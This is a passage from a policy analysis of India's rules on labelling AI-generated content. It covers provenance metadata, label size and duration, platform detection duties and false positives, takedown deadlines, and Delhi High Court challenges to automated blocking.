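With these numbers, labels would have to reach at least 34 of the 100 deceptive clips before an unlabelled clip became safer than before. Labelling 20 of them is a real gain, but whether it outweighs the loss depends on how much more people trust the unlabelled clips. A labelling rule should therefore aim to reach deceptive clips, and the total number of labels is a poor measure of its success.

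### The limits of embedded metadata

Metadata lets software recognise a synthetic file without covering any of the picture. WITNESS and the industry body DSCI both favour the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. WITNESS asks for "tamper-evident" metadata, meaning software can detect changes to the record, although someone could still delete the whole record.

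NDTV's *How India's 10% Visibility Rule And Permanent Metadata Reset AI Law* describes metadata as designed to stay with content as people share it. It can stay if every service along the way keeps it. But a screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and a platform can drop the metadata when it converts an upload to another format. WITNESS therefore proposed that intermediaries preserve and display metadata, without being liable when nobody attached any.

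It also suggested invisible watermarks and fingerprints. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it has a better chance of surviving a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it. A fingerprint is a compact description of the content that a company keeps in a database and compares with later files. Nothing has to be embedded in the file, but only someone with access to the database can use the fingerprint. With all of these methods, a mark is good evidence that content is synthetic, but the lack of one proves very little, since most genuine photographs have none either.

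The draft named no technical standard. Nishith Desai Associates warned that companies would adopt incompatible systems, so a platform might be unable to read marks added by another company's tool. WITNESS was more concerned about privacy, because embedded identifiers could make people trackable. The draft required the identifier to reveal the tool, not the user, but it also required the identifier to be "unique". A company that took this to mean a separate number for every file could match those numbers to its customers' accounts. Someone who used AI to disguise the face of a witness to police violence might then be traced. WITNESS proposed wording that would have barred the metadata from identifying users without their explicit consent.

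### The dispute over a fixed size

Krishnan argued that labelling lets people examine content knowing its origin, and that large technology companies have the skill to do it. Both reasons support a prominent label, but neither explains why it should cover ten percent rather than three. Nishith Desai Associates called the figure arbitrary and noted that MeitY had given no rationale for it. The best argument for a number is that anyone can check it, whereas a company told only to make its label "prominent" may decide that a small grey logo in the corner is enough.

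WITNESS called the ten percent overlay "impractical, inaccessible, and incompatible with existing global standards". It proposed a marker suited to the content, such as one at the start or in an accompanying notice. BABL AI's *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that Nasscom, the Indian software industry's main association, and BSA, an international software trade group, also asked for flexible rules in line with other countries'. It adds that the industry warned that rigid requirements would burden smaller firms. Krishnan's point about large companies does not address this concern, since the draft had no exemption for small ones.

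Nishith Desai Associates suggested visible labels for high-risk content and machine-readable marks alone for the rest. Most harmless pictures would then have needed no visible label, but the tool would have had to classify each picture's risk without information about how people would use it.

The European Union's AI Act avoids much of the draft's confusion by separating the two kinds of mark. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, and people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. WITNESS points out that the Act sets no minimum size for the disclosure.

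### The February rules

MeitY dropped the ten percent figure from the 2026 amendment, as the law firm Freshfields confirms, although NDTV's headline still referred to a "10% visibility rule". According to JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, visual labels must instead be prominent, "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable", and audio needs a "prominently prefixed" disclosure. This settles the argument over the first tenth of a recording, because the notice must come at the beginning but no longer has to last six minutes in an hour-long podcast.

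In addition to the label, the February rules require companies to embed permanent metadata or another suitable technical record of origin, including a unique identifier for the computer resource that made or modified the content, "to the extent technically feasible". This is a large improvement on the draft, since metadata can now record the content's origin without being visible. Tying the identifier to the tool also reduces the privacy problem, though it does not stop a company from keeping its own records of who made what. The feasibility condition is vague. A company could argue that a file format has no room for metadata, and the rule does not make clear whether the company must then use a different format.

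The ban on enabling removal survived. MeitY's FAQs give "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" as examples of options that tools may not offer.

### The continuous-label proposal

Two months after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed to tighten them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Proposes Stricter AI Norms* (2026), the change of 21 April would replace the wording on "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content". DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels* reports that officials called compliance with the existing standard unsatisfactory. Their example was a five-minute AI video labelled for only the first five seconds, so that someone who starts watching at the two-minute mark never sees the label.

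This is a good argument, and it applies even more strongly to excerpts. People often repost ten seconds from the middle of a longer video, and a continuous label would appear in every such clip unless someone cropped or blurred it. The proposal would also rule out the opening marker that WITNESS had suggested. Mondaq describes the change as a move from a subjective to an objective standard. The standard is objective about how long the label must stay, but people can still disagree about whether a small label is "clearly visible".

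The same reasoning should apply to sound, since a listener can join a podcast halfway through, but the proposal changes only the wording on visual display. MeitY had good reason not to extend the change to audio, because a continuous spoken warning would make a recording unlistenable. A short notice repeated at intervals could have been a compromise.

The rule also doesn't say whether "the content" means a whole work or only its synthetic part, which matters for documentaries that mix real and synthetic footage. Suppose an hour-long film includes a ten-second AI reconstruction of a train crash. If "the content" means the film, the label must stay on screen through more than 59 minutes of genuine footage, and viewers will be misled about nearly all of it. If it means the reconstruction, the label appears only for the ten seconds when viewers need it. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen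 label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) assumes the second meaning, which is the sensible one, but MeitY could easily have written it into the rule.

MeitY does not appear to have notified the continuous label by December 2026, so "prominent" remains the standard. On 6 August, Prasada told Parliament that the duty was one of clear labelling and traceable metadata, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports that later that month an official said MeitY might separately notify another part of the spring package, the rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines. If that rule were in force, MeitY could try to require continuous labels through a guideline, without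 amending the labelling rule. Platforms could reply that a guideline has to be consistent with the rules, which require only that labels be prominent.

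## User declarations and checks by large platforms

Draft rule 4(1A) gave large platforms a duty of their own, separate from the labelling duty on AI tools. They had to find out whether each upload was synthetic before anyone saw it. MeitY's text set out three steps:

1. The platform had to require users to declare whether the information was SGI.
2. It had to check the answer through "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", which could include automated tools, taking account of the information's nature, format and source.
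3. If the declaration or the check "confirms" that the information was SGI, it had to show a clear and prominent label or notice.

The duty covered "any information", and the draft's definition of SGI included text, so a platform would have had to ask even someone posting a one-line comment whether it was synthetically generated. Many people could not have answered. Someone who reposts a video from a family chat, for example, rarely knows how it was made and could honestly but wrongly answer "no". Nishith Desai Associates noted that the draft set no penalty for false declarations. Platforms can set their own penalties. According to *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, YouTube may add a label itself or remove content if a creator consistently fails to disclose.

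The draft did not explain what made a check reasonable. Nishith Desai Associates observed that this might vary with a platform's size, technology and resources. That flexibility is sensible, but it left platforms unable to know in advance whether they had done enough. The simplest check is to read a file's metadata, which rarely marks a genuine video as synthetic but misses every synthetic file that has lost its metadata. The draft also made no allowance for live broadcasts, which are harder to deal with because a platform cannot check footage before it exists.

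### One video in four cases

Suppose a user uploads an AI-made video of a railway bridge collapsing, realistic enough to count as SGI.

| User's declaration | Detector | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| True ("synthetic") | Correct | Label |
| True ("synthetic") | Wrong: finds nothing | Label, because the declaration is enough |
| False ("not synthetic") | Correct | Label, because the check is enough |
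| False ("not synthetic") | Wrong: finds nothing | No label, and the platform may be in breach |

Under the draft, either the user's declaration or the platform's own check was enough to require a label, so a fake would go unlabelled only if both missed it. But a single mistaken signal could also put a label on a genuine video. If a passer-by filmed a real bridge collapse and truthfully declared the video "not synthetic", the platform's detector might still flag it, and the platform would then tell viewers it was synthetic. The platform could have argued that a detector's score does not "confirm" anything, but the draft set no threshold. It also gave the passer-by no way to contest the label.

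China's 2025 labelling measures handle this case more cautiously. A platform that finds traces of AI generation but no supporting metadata or declaration labels the content as "suspected" synthetic (translation published by Sidley, 2025). YouTube lets creators correct most automatic labels, except on videos made with its own AI tools, carrying C2PA metadata or labelled after manual review. MeitY could have added either safeguard without weakening the rule much. The right to correct a label would have helped the passer-by more, since a "suspected" label still casts doubt on real footage.

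### Private messages

The rule applied to any large platform that enables "displaying, uploading, or publishing" information. Sending a photo through a messaging app normally uploads it to the company's servers, so the wording covered private messages, even though MeitY's explanatory note limited the duties to public content. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company cannot run a detector on its servers, because only the sender and the recipient can read them. It would have had to check the photo on the sender's phone before encrypting it.

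A court might well have followed the explanatory note, because "displaying" and "publishing" both suggest an audience. But "uploading" does not, and MeitY's summary of the February rules uses the same three verbs, so the doubt remains.

### Reasonable effort or a guaranteed result

Under a proviso to rule 4(1A), a platform failed in its due diligence if it became aware, or if someone otherwise established, that it had "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetically generated information in breach of the rules. "Knowingly" might apply to all three verbs or only to "permitted", in which case a platform could be in breach for failing to act on a fake it had never noticed. Applying it to all three is the better reading, because a platform cannot act on content it does not know about.

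The draft also left unclear when a platform becomes "aware" that a post is AI-generated. Nishith Desai Associates asked whether a user's report is enough, or whether the platform must first investigate. It would be strange if a report were enough, since anyone could then make a platform "aware" that a genuine video was fake. More plausibly, a report gives the platform a reason to investigate, and ignoring it would make it harder to show reasonable effort.

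The Explanation after the proviso caused more difficulty. It extended the platform's responsibility to taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures" to verify declarations and "to ensure that no synthetically generated information is published" unless it has a declaration or label. The February rules kept this text, and summaries of them disagree about what it means. Hogan Lovells describes a duty to take reasonable measures to do both. SCC Online (2026) lists separate responsibilities to take reasonable steps to check declarations and to ensure that nothing synthetic appears without a proper declaration or label. Under SCC Online's reading, a platform that missed a single synthetic video would be in breach even if its detection tools were good.

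The wording supports Hogan Lovells's reading, because "measures to verify and to ensure" is ordinary English and a responsibility that "extends to ensure" something is not. If the rule required a guarantee, the instruction to use reasonable measures would also have little purpose, since a platform would be liable for every miss anyway. But losing safe harbour is serious, so a careful platform would plan for the stricter reading and set its detector to flag anything doubtful, which would put labels on more genuine videos.

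### Safe harbour for removals

A cautious platform might also delete a video it was unsure about instead of labelling it. The draft's proviso to rule 3(1)(b) kept safe harbour for platforms that removed content, but only if the content was a kind of harmful information listed in that rule. A harmless AI video of a waterfall probably falls outside that list, so a platform that deleted it only because it had no label could not have relied on the proviso.

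The February version is wider than the draft. According to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), it protects removals made to comply with the due diligence and complaints duties, including removals by automated tools. Neither version mentions labelling.

### How many labels would be wrong

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many items when most of what it examines is genuine. Suppose users upload one million items, of which 5 percent are synthetic. A detector that catches 90 percent of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones would flag 45,000 synthetic items and 47,500 genuine ones.

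| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Genuine | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 92,500 | 907,500 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong. For 90 percent of flags to be right at the same catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.5 percent of genuine items, a tenth of the assumed rate.

Honest declarations improve the overall result but make the detector's flags less reliable. If users declare half the synthetic items, the platform can label those 25,000 without a detector. The detector catches 22,500 of the other 25,000 but still wrongly flags 47,500 genuine items, so fewer than a third of its flags on uploads declared "not synthetic" are correct. A platform that automatically overrides these declarations when the detector flags an upload will therefore contradict more truthful users than untruthful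 ones.

The assumption that 5 percent of uploads are synthetic also fits the February definition better than the draft's. Under the draft, nearly every retouched phone photo counted as SGI, so a detector designed to find only AI-made fakes would have missed most of what it covered. The February exclusions for routine editing create a different problem, because a detector may detect that software changed a picture but not whether the change was material.

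Tests on real deepfakes suggest that 90 percent is optimistic for many detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024. On a measure of how reliably a detector ranks fakes above genuine items, open-source models scored 50 percent lower on video, 48 percent lower on audio and 45 percent lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since, so these numbers are mainly a reason to distrust accuracy figures from laboratory datasets.

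In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 percent. The audit predates India's rules and measured missing labels, not wrong ones, but it shows that large companies with access to provenance metadata were failing at the easier part of the task.

### The legal objections

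Critics can object that rule 4(1A) requires general monitoring, since a platform has to examine everything to find the few items that need a label. Indian law, unlike the European Union's Digital Services Act, has no express ban on general monitoring, so the objection has to rest on the design of section 79 or on the constitutional rights to free speech and privacy. MeitY could reply that the check leads to a label and leaves the speech online. This is a fair answer for public posts but a much weaker one for private messages, because inspecting them is itself an intrusion. Even for public posts, it does not explain why the check had to come before publication. Letting platforms check within an hour of posting would have interfered less and still informed most viewers of a widely shared video.

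Another objection relies on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). The Supreme Court held that platforms gain "actual knowledge" of unlawful content only through a court order or government notification, because companies like Google could not be expected to judge millions of private requests. Rule 4(1A) would require platforms to make similar judgements about every upload.

The government's best answer is that the case concerned the removal of unlawful content under section 79(3), while rule 4(1A) sets a due diligence condition under section 79(2) and requires only a label. Whether a video is synthetic is also a question of fact, which a company can decide more easily than whether the video is defamatory. But the court applied the same reading to a removal duty in the 2011 due diligence rules, so calling a duty "due diligence" does not exempt it from the judgment. The distinction between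 labelling and removal is the more persuasive part of the answer, but it does not support the parts of the February rules that require blocking.

MeitY's power to impose these duties by rule could also be challenged. The draft cited section 87 of the Act, which lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, including guidelines for intermediaries under section 79. Such rules cannot go beyond the Act. A challenger would argue that Parliament protected companies that passively carry other people's content, and that a ministry cannot turn that protection into a duty to inspect and classify all such content. The government would point out that section 79(2) itself requires intermediaries to follow the guidelines the government prescribes.

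The government's argument is plausible if the duty is to make a reasonable effort, but harder to defend if platforms must guarantee that nothing synthetic appears unlabelled, since "diligence" ordinarily means care, not success. The courts do enforce the Act's limits. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment to the IT Rules partly because it exceeded the Act. That amendment had created a government unit to identify false news about the government's work.

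### What the February rules kept and added

The February 2026 rules kept the declaration, the check, the label, the proviso and the Explanation. These provisions were already law when some reports in August 2026 presented them as a new proposal. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the official gazette on 26 February, corrects references to criminal statutes in the notification of 10 February.

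MeitY also added duties that the October draft had not contained. JSA notes that the draft left the existing removal deadlines alone, so people who commented on it had no occasion to address the new ones. MeitY's FAQs give the changes:

| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content on a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images after a complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
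| Resolve other complaints seeking removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

A site that removed a morphed clip of a surgeon 20 hours after a complaint would have met the old deadline but would miss the new two-hour one. The new limit is valuable to victims of intimate fakes, but it leaves platforms little time to establish whether a complaint is true. A politician could report a genuine recording as a fake, and a platform worried about its safe harbour might remove it before investigating.

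The February rules also require companies whose tools help people make or spread SGI to use technical measures against prohibited classes of it. As JSA describe them, these are:

- child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery, and obscene or privacy-invading content;
- false documents and false electronic records;
- content about preparing, developing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
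- false depictions of a person or event in a manner likely to deceive.

This was a significant change because the draft had relied mainly on disclosure. To apply the last class, a platform has to judge whether a video would deceive people as well as whether it is synthetic. Wrongly blocking a video also does more damage than wrongly labelling it, because people can no longer watch it.

Users also face clearer consequences. According to MeitY, a company must act against people who share unlawful SGI or otherwise violate the rules or its terms, for example by suspending their accounts. If a platform's terms require truthful declarations, this duty partly fills the gap that Nishith Desai Associates found in the draft.

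The last major addition concerned rule 4(4), which previously required large platforms only to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find certain content, including copies of material already removed under legal orders. According to MeitY's FAQs, the amendment made using such tools mandatory, though the measures must still be reasonable and appropriate.

### The Delhi High Court cases

Rule 4(4) led to two cases in the Delhi High Court in November 2026. The legal news site LiveLaw asked the court to restore access in India to two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw (2026) reports that the court issued notice on 19 November, asking the other side to respond. The petition also challenges mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules.

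Manu Jain brought the other case. He is a national secretary of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party. According to *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026), Jain alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of Rahul Gandhi, the Leader of the Opposition, as keywords for blocking posts on Facebook and Instagram. Between 29 September and 23 November, party members received notices that their posts were unavailable in India. The posts included birthday wishes, a wedding invitation to Gandhi and material about a lecture at the University of Chicago, which Meta blocked and restored on the same day. The petition states that the notices cited an automated system required by the IT Rules but disclosed no order. *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes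 the petition as a challenge to the constitutional validity of rule 4(4).

Both cases attack automated blocking, not the duty to label synthetic content. A win for either petitioner could leave rule 4(1A) untouched.

Jain's allegation is also hard to reconcile with the text of rule 4(4), which Jha quotes as covering information "exactly identical" in content to what a platform has already restricted. A wedding invitation and a restricted political video are not identical just because both show Gandhi. If Meta did block by name or face, it went further than the rule required, and the court could order it to restore the posts without striking down the rule. Jain could answer that a mandatory duty, backed by the threat of losing safe harbour, encourages companies to block too much. The court had not ruled on that argument by early December 2026.
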